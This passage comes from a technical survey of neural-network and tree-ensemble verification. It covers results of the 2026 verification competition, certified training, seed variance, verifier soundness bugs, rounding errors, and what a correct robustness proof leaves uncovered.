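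In the competition, six of the 12 certificate queries had proofs and the other six had counterexamples. The benchmark supplies a basic certificate and an improved one for each task, so it includes some certificates that developers did not expect to pass.

### A tumour model that contradicts itself

Chandra and colleagues trained a gradient-boosted ensemble to predict whether a breast lump is malignant from measurements of its cells. One feature, mean concave points, roughly describes how many inward dents the cells' outlines have. More dents usually indicate a higher risk of cancer. With all other features fixed, the model gave these predictions:

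| Mean concave points | Predicted probability of malignancy |
|---|---|
| 0.05069 | 80 per cent |
| 0.05259 | 29 per cent |
| 0.05390 | 71 per cent |

A rise of less than 4 per cent in the feature changes the answer from malignant to benign, and a further rise of 2.5 per cent changes it back. Three oncologists independently confirmed this glitch as an anomaly.

Their judgement of the reversal does not settle whether a patient could ever receive these predictions. Chandra and colleagues mention 31 fixed feature values, but their table lists 21, which fits the model's total of 22 features. One of these values, a standard error of −0.6 for the cell radius, is impossible because a standard error cannot be negative.

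Other values contradict each other, so no patient could have this record. In this dataset, the "worst" value of a feature is the average of the three largest measurements, so it cannot be smaller than the mean over all cells. But the worst area is 653.59 while the mean area is 698.8, and the worst symmetry is 0.19885 while the mean is 0.2. The worst area also conflicts with the worst radius of 16.84, since a circle of that radius has an area of about 891.

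The model may still show the same reversal for a real patient. If no tree has a threshold between −0.6 and a small positive standard error, the model treats the two alike. To find out, an engineer could repeat the search with three extra linear rules:

radius error ≥ 0, mean area ≤ worst area, mean symmetry ≤ worst symmetry.

If the solver still finds a reversal, the engineer should compare its width with the measurement error. Two samples from the same lump could easily differ by 4 per cent, and the diagnosis would then depend on which one the laboratory measured.

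If the solver proves that no reversal exists under these rules, the engineer can dismiss the original reversal as an artefact of impossible inputs, as long as the hospital's software rejects such records.

### When is a violation an error?

In the same study, Chandra and colleagues tried to separate faults from class changes that the data explain. They used ijcnn1, a dataset about misfires in a combustion engine, and an ensemble that other researchers had trained for robustness. Chen and colleagues' tree verifier found 258 robustness violations around 2,200 test points. For each violation, Chandra and colleagues looked at the training examples within the same distance of the test point.

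A violation counts as anticipated if those examples include both classes, since the correct answer probably changes nearby. It is unanticipated if there are at least two examples and all have the same class, and inconclusive if there are fewer than two. Of the 258 violations, 35 were anticipated, 137 were unanticipated and 86 were inconclusive.

The table compares these results with those for an ordinary ijcnn1 model and two small breast-cancer models, which have four trees and eight features. The perturbation radius ε is a share of each feature's range.

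| Model | ε | Anticipated | Unanticipated | Inconclusive | Glitches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ijcnn1, ordinary training | 0.004 | 133 | 217 | 46 | 31 |
| ijcnn1, robust training | 0.004 | 35 | 137 | 86 | 34 |
| Breast cancer, ordinary training | 0.067 | 104 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Breast cancer, robust training | 0.278 | 190 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Robust training cut the number of violations in the ijcnn1 model from 396 to 258 but did not reduce the number of glitches. A developer who tracked only robustness would therefore have missed the glitches.

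In the breast-cancer figures, the categories depend strongly on ε. When ε is 0.278, the neighbourhood of a test point can cover more than half of each feature's range, so it will often contain both healthy and ill patients, and almost any violation counts as anticipated. The model could still be wrong about the patient at the centre. An unanticipated violation does not prove an error either, because two nearby training examples with the same label are weak evidence that the correct answer never changes between them.

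Another way to sort violations is by the model's confidence, as Zhao and colleagues do for fairness. This works well for a model whose output changes gradually, because its confidence is close to 50 per cent where the class changes. But the output of a tree ensemble can jump. The tumour model's answer changes from 80 per cent malignant to 71 per cent benign. This violation would still count with a threshold of 75 per cent, because one of the two answers exceeds it.

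Neither method helps if the distance between two rows has no meaning. In Zhao and colleagues' example loan model, income is a real number, age is a whole number and race is a code from 0 to 4. If the engineer allowed the race code to change by 1, the verifier would compare group 1 with groups 0 and 2 but not with group 4, even though the codes are only labels. The fairness definition avoids this by letting protected features take any other value.

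## How large a model can be verified, and what does it cost in accuracy?

The best verifiers settle every query about the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 units each, but on Boeing's far larger landing network, proofs of robustness to noise succeeded only at a very small radius. The broadest evidence on networks between these sizes comes from the 2026 verification competition, which ran 13 tools on 467 networks in its main track.

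### How the competition works

Each query consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which normally total at most six hours, so a benchmark with 200 images allows about 100 seconds per image. All the tools run on rented machines of equal cost. Ten of the 13 tools, including the top eight, used a machine with a graphics processor.

A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and an undecided query earns nothing. There is no bonus for speed. The organisers then scale the results so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. The regular track has 24 benchmarks, so the maximum total is 2,400. A benchmark enters this track if at least half of the participants vote for it, which probably favours networks that most tools can already handle.

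Ladner and colleagues report these results for the four leading tools and for SuperSimple, the deliberately basic one:

| Tool | Score | Settled (of 3,373) | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

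NeuralSAT would have come third without the penalties for its wrong answers. SuperSimple found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27 per cent as many proofs, so the more elaborate methods help mainly with proving specifications.

α,β-CROWN settled 94 per cent of the queries, but an engineer with a new network should not expect the same success rate. Almost a third of the queries (1,080) come from one benchmark of small text classifiers with 30 inputs, and both leading tools settled all of them. Proposers also choose which images and radii to include.

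Developers can also tune their tools to the benchmarks before the competition. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, instead ran verifiers as an ordinary user would, on 79 image classifiers. The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time. No verifier was best on every problem, and the leading ones often solved different queries, so a user could settle more queries by running several. Those tools are now several years old. NeuralSAT's result may be a better guide to what an ordinary user can expect from today's tools, because its developers say it needs no tuning.

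### A verifier written by a coding agent

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third, according to Kaulen and colleagues. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, comes from Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University. They call it "vibe-coded", which means that people describe the program they want and an AI model writes the code. They built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model.

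Vibecheck mostly combines methods already in the research literature: bound propagation, α-CROWN-style tuning of slopes, mixed-integer programming and two ways of describing sets of values more precisely than boxes do. Its developers describe only its branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors as "maybe new".

Vibecheck came second because it worked on almost every benchmark. It took first or joint first place on 15 of the 24, and the organisers counted none of its answers as wrong. On a benchmark that tests the stability of a small drone's controller, it settled all 80 queries, while PyRAT settled eight. Its biggest loss to α,β-CROWN was on traffic signs, where it found 22 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 36. That benchmark accounts for 39 of the 65 points by which Vibecheck trailed α,β-CROWN overall.

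An older verifier from the same group, nnenum, came eleventh. This suggests that a coding agent can save specialists years of programming, but the task suited an agent unusually well. The methods had already been published, and many of the benchmarks came from earlier years, so the developers could compare each new version with known results. Bak also had years of experience building verifiers.

### Why the number of parameters misleads

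People usually measure a network's size by its number of parameters, meaning its weights and biases. In the competition, parameter count was a poor predictor of how many queries a tool could settle.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
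| Generators of road images | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

VGG-16 classifies ImageNet photographs. Some of its 18 specifications let a single pixel change, while others let all 150,528 input values change. The first layer applies 64 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels. If one pixel changes, at most 9 × 64 = 576 of the layer's 3.2 million units can change, and the verifier can treat the others as constants. The effect spreads to more units in later layers.

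Almost three-quarters of VGG-16's parameters are in one layer with only 4,096 ReLU units. More weights add arithmetic to each bound computation, but each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases to check. A layer with 100 million weights and few undecided units may therefore be easier to verify than a much smaller layer with many. The perturbation radius also matters, because a proof that covers all 150,528 input values may allow only a tiny change in each.

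The vision transformers have about 1/2,000 as many parameters as VGG-16, but α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 queries undecided. Each query allows every colour value in a 32 by 32 photograph to change by up to 1/255 of its range. The transformers' attention layers make them hard to verify. These networks had already been made much smaller than usual for the benchmark, with two or three layers, and they classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

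The proposers removed images that a simple bound could prove robust and images on which an attack succeeded, so the 123 proofs are a share of the harder cases, not of all images. Another tool, ACT, received credit for all 200, but the benchmark has so few known counterexamples that it might not expose a false proof. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, which uses photographs in 100 classes, also leaves out images that CROWN can prove robust.

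Two networks that compute exactly the same function can differ in difficulty. A benchmark called ReluSplitter rewrites networks so that more of their ReLUs are undecided. One way to do this is to replace a unit whose input z always lies between 2 and 4, and which therefore always outputs z, with

ReLU(z − 3) − ReLU(3 − z) + 3.

This formula also equals z, but both of its ReLUs switch at z = 3. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 queries in this benchmark, PyRAT settled 94, and SuperSimple settled 52.

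### Training a network so that proofs succeed

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Ordinary training reduces the loss on each training image. Interval-bound training computes lower and upper bounds on each class's score over the whole pixel ball around the image. It then reduces the loss for the worst case, using the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for every other class.

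Suppose interval bounds place the "vehicle" score between 1.0 and 3.0 and the "person" score between 0.2 and 1.4 for all images in a ball around a photograph of a vehicle. The training program uses the worst combination, 1.0 for "vehicle" and 1.4 for "person", which would be an error, even if no image in the ball produces both scores. It changes the weights until, for example, the lower bound for "vehicle" is 1.6 and the upper bound for "person" is 1.2. Interval bounds alone then prove that the network never prefers "person" in this ball.

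Because interval bounds are so loose, the network has to keep the range of every unit narrow. This restricts what it can learn and reduces its accuracy. A method called MTL-IBP relaxes the requirement by mixing two losses:

L = (1 − λ) · L_attack + λ · L_interval, with λ between 0 and 1.

L_attack is the loss on the worst image that an attack finds in the ball. A small λ usually preserves more accuracy, but the interval bounds may then be too loose for a proof, in which case a verifier has to use branch and bound.

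Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University contributed a benchmark of six classifiers trained with MTL-IBP. Two of the datasets appear in the table below. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains larger ones in 200 classes. α,β-CROWN checked 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
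|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Ordinary training can give more than 95 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, although with different networks. At a radius of 2/255, a developer might give up about 12 percentage points of accuracy to get a guarantee on two-thirds of the images. At 8/255, the drop in accuracy is nearly 40 points and the guarantee covers about a third of the images. 8/255 is about 0.03, less than the 0.05 in the Airbus noise queries.

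Certified accuracy counts an undecided image as a failure. The share of images classified correctly and robustly is between 66.0 and 72.6 per cent for the first network in the table, and between 60.3 and 74.6 per cent for the wider network at the same radius. The wider network may therefore be the more robust of the two, despite its lower certified accuracy.

Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 reached the time limit, which adds up to about 35 days of computing without an answer. The competition used 60 of the checks, chosen to include many slow ones. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16.

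### The effect of the random seed

Training the same network twice can produce very different guarantees. The starting weights and the order of the training images are random, and a number called the seed fixes both. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small residual networks on handwritten digits, changing only the seed. They stopped training each network when its accuracy reached 99.4 per cent. They then used α,β-CROWN to try to prove each one robust around the same 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image.

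At an ε of 0.007, the proofs succeeded for 54.3 per cent of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks. The gap between the best and the worst network reached 83 points. The standard deviation of their test accuracy was only 0.057 points, so a developer could hardly have used it to predict which network would be hard to certify.

The spread looks especially large at a radius of 0.007 because the average share of proofs falls from 81.6 per cent at 0.006 to 22.3 per cent at 0.008. If one network tolerates slightly smaller changes than another on most images, its result at 0.007 can be far lower. Comparing the largest radius that each network tolerates would probably show a smaller relative difference.

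Le and Cao repeated the experiment with networks that detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. The standard deviation across networks was 11.8 points at the largest radius and 4.9 to 6.3 points at the other five. With only 100 images, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 5 points between networks that are equally robust overall, so the smaller figures are weak evidence of real differences.

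The digit networks that did well on one half of the images also did well on the other half, with a correlation of at least 0.966. For the frost networks, the correlation was as low as 0.311. A developer who picks the best of ten digit networks is therefore likely to get one that also does better on new images, but the best frost network may have done best on its test images only by chance.

Le and Cao compare these spreads with the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reported a confidence interval. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, less than the largest standard deviation on either dataset. But Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way. Researchers in this field often design or train networks to make robustness easier to prove, which could also make the results more consistent. Repeating the experiment with MTL-IBP would test this. Until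 then, an improvement of a few points from a single training run is weak evidence for a new method.

The spread does not weaken a proof about a finished network, but a developer who retrains it may find that far fewer proofs succeed.

### Lipschitz-constrained networks

A developer can avoid the search for proofs by limiting how much the network can amplify a change. A network f is 1-Lipschitz if

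‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ for every x and x′.

Here the double bars denote the total length of a change, as in randomised smoothing. If every layer has this property, the whole network has it too.

The proof then needs only one run of the network. When the input moves a distance r, the gap between two scores can shrink by at most √2 · r, because one score can fall while the other rises. If the highest score leads by m, the class stays the same for every image closer than

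r = m/√2.

With scores of 2.1 and 1.4, the lead is 0.7 and the radius is about 0.49. The calculation is fast enough to repeat for every camera frame and, unlike smoothing, it needs no random sampling.

This method is of little use for an ordinary network. If each of 20 layers can double the length of a change, the method can only guarantee that the whole network lengthens it by a factor of at most 2²⁰, or about a million, and the guaranteed radius shrinks by the same factor. Developers therefore have to build the constraint into the network before training, which restricts what it can learn.

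*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps the weight matrices orthogonal throughout training, so they can rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Instead of using convolutions, the network shifts values to neighbouring positions. Neither operation amplifies changes in its input. The team scaled this design to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet. At a radius of 1, certified accuracy rose by up to 8 percentage points over earlier Lipschitz-constrained networks.

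As with smoothing, such a radius allows very little change to a whole photograph. If all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image shift equally, each can move by 0.0026, about two-thirds of a grey level. The smallest uniform brightness change that an 8-bit image can record is one full grey level, so the guarantee at this radius does not cover it.

### Full-size camera images

Perception networks in vehicles and aircraft often take much larger images than the benchmarks use. The competition includes an object detector based on YOLOv2, a widely used network that draws boxes around objects. This version replaces the main part of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, while the original normally takes 416 by 416. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 queries. The specification requires only that at least one box still identifies the right object with enough confidence,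 so a proof does not rule out false detections elsewhere.

One benchmark from Collins Aerospace has 1.2 million input values, as many as a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels. Four tools settled all six of its queries, and every answer was a counterexample. Tools can therefore find failures in inputs of this size, but these results include no proofs. In another detection benchmark, only two inputs can vary. Four tools settled all 39 of its queries, with 11 proofs and 28 counterexamples.

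An engineer is most likely to get a useful proof about a full-size detector when the condition being tested, such as a change in brightness, can be described with one or two unknowns. If every pixel can vary independently, the engineer may have to pass small crops to a small classifier, as Airbus did, or accept the accuracy loss from certified training. A classifier that is right on only 57 per cent of ordinary images would be unacceptable for detecting people on a taxiway, even if every proof about it were correct.

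## Can the proof itself be wrong?

A model can violate a well-written specification that a verifier has reported as proved. The verifier is a program, so even if its method is sound, its code may contain a bug or round a number in the wrong direction. The deployed model may also differ slightly from the file that the verifier analysed.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 verification competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as an incorrect result or a missing counterexample. Ladner and colleagues report these totals for the regular track:

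| Tool | Count | Benchmarks with most of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | text classifiers (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | text classifiers (86), planted counterexamples (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | text classifiers (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | logic formulas (14) |
| ACT | 10 | slanted digits (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | generators of road images (2) |
| CORA | 1 | logic formulas (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | planted counterexamples (1) |

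The count mixes errors of very different seriousness. A false proof could let a dangerous model into service, while a false counterexample wastes an engineer's time, though the engineer can catch it by running the network on the reported input. A tool also receives the penalty if it correctly reports a violation but supplies no usable input.

Most of Agate's errors are probably of this last kind. Agate is an early prototype, and a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples it reported. On five benchmarks, its number of penalties equals the number of known counterexamples. The aircraft-part networks, for example, have 17 of each. But on the power-grid benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 queries, which leaves only seven that could have a violation. Agate has 15 penalties there, so at least eight of its reported violations contradict a proof.

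The totals for NeuralSAT and nnenum do not separate false proofs from unusable counterexamples. An engineer choosing between these tools would need that breakdown more than the totals.

### Why false proofs go unnoticed

In verification competitions, usually nobody knows in advance whether a specification is true. When a tool reports a proof, the organisers can refute it only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. A false proof therefore earns full marks if the counterexample is too hard for the other tools to find.

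In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every specification in the vision-transformer benchmark, and no participant found a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. In 2026, ACT reported 200 proofs on the same benchmark, and again no participant found a counterexample. ACT's proofs may be correct, but the benchmark's proposers warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

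Some results credited as proofs come from methods that are not claimed to be sound. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for the extremes, and reports a proof if the range it finds contains no violation. The true range may be wider, so the tool's developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. SobolBox still received credit for nine proofs on the road-image generators, including one for a query that α,β-CROWN left undecided.

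### What the bugs looked like

Zhou and colleagues traced one group of false proofs to average pooling, a layer that replaces each patch of an image with its average. The window that selects each patch can move by its full width or by less, in which case the patches overlap. The library auto_LiRPA assumed that the step always equalled the window's width, so it computed wrong bounds without warning when the two differed. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both used this library, and on one test network with nine known counterexamples, each reported nine false proofs when it split ReLUs.

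Another bug affected specifications with several possible violations, such as the three wrong answers that the taxiing classifier could give for a person. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) found that a popular verifier, which they do not name, could return the result of the last check alone. If "negative", the most dangerous wrong answer, could win but the last class checked could not, the verifier could still report a proof. The bug appeared only with a certain mixed-integer step switched on, and the developers have since fixed it.

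In tests with planted counterexamples, the 2023 version of Marabou also reported false proofs in 19 of 20 cases for small vision transformers and in all ten cases for a network with tanh units. Its developers suspect the fault lies in its interaction with the commercial solver Gurobi, but nobody has found the exact fault.

### Rounding

Most verification methods reason about real numbers, while a deployed network computes with a limited number of digits. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, so the order of addition can change a sum:

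(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

In the first line, the format cannot represent 100,000,001, so the computer rounds it back to 100,000,000. In a real network, the order of addition depends on the hardware and software. One processor may add 1,000 terms in sequence, while a graphics processor adds them in blocks and combines the subtotals. The same network file can therefore give slightly different scores on two machines.

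Trained networks usually have much smaller values than this example, and their rounding errors are smaller too. These errors matter when a specification holds or fails by a tiny amount. The network may then violate a specification that is true in exact arithmetic. Rounding can also make the verifier's own calculations wrong, for instance by turning a lower bound of −0.0000001 into +0.0000001. α,β-CROWN can use 64-bit numbers to make its own errors far smaller, but this does not change how the deployed network rounds.

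Troxell and colleagues tested such close cases by calculating the exact radius, the smallest change that alters the answer, for some small networks and then running verifiers at radii just below it. At 99.9 per cent of the exact radius, several tools reported violations that should not exist. These errors are on the safer side because they reject a robust network. However, the mixed-integer solver that calculated the exact radius also works with rounded numbers, so the answer treated as correct is least certain in the closest cases.

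### Which counterexamples count?

Rounding also makes counterexamples hard to judge. Suppose a specification covers temperatures up to 90 °C and requires a risk of at least 0.5. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance on the constraints, so an input slightly above 90 °C could count as a counterexample. This effectively changed the specification, so the organisers could accept both a proof of the original and a counterexample to the relaxed version.

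Since 2026, the input has had to meet the specification exactly. The organisers run it through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes networks stored in the ONNX exchange format. If the resulting risk is 0.49, the violation is confirmed, and any tool that reported a proof is penalised. If the risk is 0.50005, it misses being a violation by less than the permitted 0.0001. The tool that reported the violation still gets full points, but a tool that reported a proof is not penalised. Two contradictory answers can therefore both earn points, but only when the risk is this close to the limit.

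The tolerance is the same for every network, regardless of output scale. It is generous for a probability but less so for larger outputs, because neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1,500 are about 0.00012 apart. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also rounds, so a borderline counterexample may fail on another machine. An engineer should repeat the run on the software and hardware that will go into service.

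### When the deployed model differs

Developers usually train a model in one program and convert it to ONNX or another format for verification and deployment. A tiny conversion error can change a tree ensemble's output a lot. Tree 1 of the two-tree alarm returns +4 at 60 °C and above. If the converted tree tests for "above 60" instead, the score at exactly 60 °C falls from 1 to −4 and the alarm stays off. A sensor that reports whole degrees would produce this reading often.

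Sometimes the verified model is a deliberate substitute for the original. One competition benchmark concerns software that finds records in a database. The original design uses one network to choose which of several others to run, and most verifiers cannot handle this selection step. The proposers therefore trained a single larger network for the benchmark, so a proof about that network does not apply to the original design.

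Quantisation stores weights with fewer digits, often as 8-bit integers, so that a network runs faster on small hardware. If 256 levels cover the range from −1 to 1, rounding can change each weight by about 0.004. In a unit that adds 1,000 weighted inputs, each as large as 1, the sum could then shift by almost 4 in the worst case. The errors normally cancel to a large extent, but a proof about the original weights does not guarantee that they will. An engineer can verify the quantised network, or prove the specification for every set of weights within the rounding error. The latest version of NNV can verify a network under changes to its weights, although quantisation may also round the layer outputs.

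Preprocessing changes the input before the model receives it. The Airbus classifier's images shrink from 224 to 32 pixels across, so each new pixel replaces a 7 by 7 block. If a white line one pixel wide crosses a black block, averaging gives 1/7, or about 0.14, while picking a single pixel gives 0 or 1. Switching between these methods can change a pixel by far more than the 0.05 that many of the noise proofs allow. Similar mistakes in a tabular model include swapped columns and temperatures in the wrong unit.

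Running the deployed system and the verified file on the same raw inputs exposes most large mismatches, but it can miss one that affects only rare inputs. Version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB specification format can refer to several networks at once, so an engineer can also use a verifier to try to prove that the original and quantised networks never differ by more than a stated amount. Version 2.0 also comes with a formal grammar and parsers, whereas under version 1.0 each tool had its own parser and accepted slightly different syntax.

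### Tests with known answers

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to catch false proofs. They trained 26 small networks on random data and planted counterexamples near the corners of some input sets. Training pushed each network to misclassify the planted inputs by a small margin and to resist attacks everywhere else. Many verifiers begin with an attack and never run their proof code if it succeeds, so the counterexamples had to be hard for attacks to find. They kept only the 206 that a strong attack, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, failed to find.

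The benchmark exposed the average-pooling bug and Marabou's false proofs, but it can miss bugs in layers that its networks don't contain and bugs that appear only in large networks. A tool that runs out of time also passes. According to Kaulen and colleagues, every specification in the 2025 competition version had a counterexample, so a tool could avoid penalties by never reporting a proof. The 2026 version also includes true specifications, and five tools received credit for 14 proofs each.

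Troxell and colleagues took the opposite approach and generated 225 specifications that should all be true. One of their designs passes each input x through

t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b),

which equals t for every x between a and b. If the input set lies within those limits, the rest of the network always receives the same values, however large it is. The specification is then true whenever the network gives the right answer for those values. Marabou reported five false violations on the 225 specifications, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one. α,β-CROWN reported none, with 193 proofs and 32 undecided.

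A program that answered "proved" to everything would score perfectly on this set. The team found the bug involving several possible violations only by using separate specifications they knew to be false. Some labels are also weaker than proofs. For 22 polynomial networks, the team searched for a violation from 50 random starting points and kept the specification if they found none.

The SAT ReLU benchmark tests for both kinds of error. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 50 logic formulas that have a solution and 50 that have none, then encoded them as networks, much like the puzzle used to show that verification is NP-complete. NeuralSAT answered all 100 correctly but received 94 penalties on other benchmarks. The SAT ReLU networks have only one hidden layer of ReLUs, so they cannot reveal faults in how a verifier handles average pooling or attention.

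A less demanding check needs no known answers. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether the values lie within the bounds it computed. If the bounds for a unit are 0 and 2 and a sample gives 2.3, the upper bound is wrong. This check could catch the average-pooling error, but not a mistake in how the program combines correct bounds into a verdict.

### Proofs that another program can check

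A verifier can also output a proof that a much simpler program can check. For the contradictory branch that β-CROWN closed with β = 1, the proof needs only that multiplier. The checker confirms that β is not negative and that the resulting bound, 0.2, is above zero, without repeating the search for β. It also has to confirm that the branches cover every case, which would expose a verifier that had left out a possible violation. If the checker uses exact fractions, its calculations have no rounding error.

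Proofs get larger and take longer to check as the number of branches grows. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, β-CROWN explored about 510,000 branches per specification, and roughly half of these would be final branches needing a bound. If each bound needed 1,000 multipliers of four bytes, the proof would be about one gigabyte. The checker can skip the search for good splits and slopes, but it still has to recompute every final bound, and using exact fractions makes that slower.

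Ladner and colleagues describe compulsory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof-producing methods work only with a specific verifier. A proof checker also cannot verify that the network file matches the deployed model, or that the deployed model uses the same rounding.

### Accounting for rounding

A verifier can protect its own bounds from rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. With three decimal places, a lower bound of 0.1234 becomes 0.123 and an upper bound of 0.1234 becomes 0.124. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness on CPUs but make no such claim for the graphics processors it uses for larger networks.

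The ranges must be wider to also cover rounding in the deployed network. For a sum of 1,000 terms, each no larger than 1, the standard worst-case error in 32-bit arithmetic is about 0.06. Actual errors are usually far smaller, so allowing for the worst case in every unit could make many true specifications impossible to prove. A simpler precaution is to require a margin, such as y > 0.001 instead of y > 0. This works only if the total rounding error stays below the margin, which someone has to justify.

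### Agreement between tools

If two verifiers prove the same specification, a bug in one is less likely to matter, provided they don't share the faulty code. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed on false proofs because both relied on auto_LiRPA. PyRAT and Marabou reported no false proofs on those networks, so comparing tools built on different code would have revealed the problem. Many verifiers also share the Gurobi solver.

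Difficult specifications are the hardest to confirm with a second verifier. In the benchmark of networks trained for robustness, α,β-CROWN proved 27 specifications and PyRAT proved only six. Both tools also read the same network file, so their agreement cannot reveal a mistake made in converting the network to that file.

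## What does a correct proof leave uncovered?

A proof guarantees the stated output for every input in the stated set, provided that the verifier has no bugs, rounding errors don't invalidate the result and the deployed model matches the verified file. Even then, an accident can happen if the camera produces an image outside the stated set, or if the guaranteed output is wrong for the situation.

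### The next image

Elboher and colleagues checked the Airbus taxiing classifier around 1,145 recorded images, about as many as a camera takes in 38 seconds at 30 frames per second. Read literally, the noise proofs cover almost nothing that an aircraft will photograph, because a new photograph will almost certainly differ from each recorded image by more than the noise radius in at least one of its 1,024 pixels.

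Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, reply that certified accuracy is informative about a whole population of images. (The ℓp distances in the title are the ones that define pixel balls and similar sets.) Let D be the source of ordinary images, and let noise or an attacker change each image by at most ε in any way. Then

certified accuracy on D ≤ accuracy on the changed images.

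An image counts towards certified accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly and gives every image within ε of it the same class. That class is right for a nearby image only if the two images have the same true class.

Developers measure certified accuracy on a finite test set, so they have to subtract a margin for chance. For n independent test images and 95 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln 20 / 2n). One CIFAR-10 network from the 2026 competition had a certified accuracy of 66.04 per cent on 10,000 images at a radius of 2/255. The margin is 1.2 points, so its accuracy on new photographs is at least 64.8 per cent under any changes of up to 2/255. Accuracy under attack cannot support this claim because it is only an upper limit.

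Like any estimate from a sample, the figure holds only if the new images come from the same source as the test images. The theorem also assumes that ordinary inputs with different correct answers are at least 2ε apart, and that a change of up to ε never alters the correct answer. Mangal and colleagues call this assumption mild. It is plausible for photographs of aircraft and people, but it fails for many sensor readings. If a reactor becomes unsafe at 90 °C and its temperature can take any value, some safe and unsafe states are arbitrarily close together.

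Engineers can partly correct for a mismatch between test images and those seen in use by weighting the results. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) combines robustness evaluation with an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. Suppose certified accuracy is 98 per cent by day and 60 per cent at dusk. If an aircraft taxis at dusk a fifth of the time and by day otherwise, its weighted certified accuracy is 90.4 per cent. The weights are estimates, and a condition missing from the profile has a weight of zero.

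### Robust but wrong

A certificate can prove that a network gives the same answer throughout a ball around an input, but that answer may be wrong. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) presents the Shadow Attack, which searches for an altered image that a classifier both misclassifies and certifies. In one example, a classifier protected by randomised smoothing certified an ImageNet photograph to a radius of 0.13 and the misclassified altered version to 0.24. Both certificates can be correct because the original lies more than 0.24 from the altered image, outside its certified ball. An operator who took a larger radius as a sign of a correct answer would trust the wrong answer more.

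The opposite fault occurs when the correct answer changes inside the ball but the network's answer does not. A few added strokes can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, and a network that has learned to ignore such strokes will still return 3. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports a study in which people judged whether altered images deserved a new label. On images where they agreed that the label had changed, a classifier designed to resist changes to a few pixels gave the new label 38 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for an ordinary classifier. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) also found that the models most resistant to small changes matched people's labels least often on such images. The samples may be small, since in one batch of the 2019 study people agreed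 that the label had changed for only 14 images and that it had not for 74.

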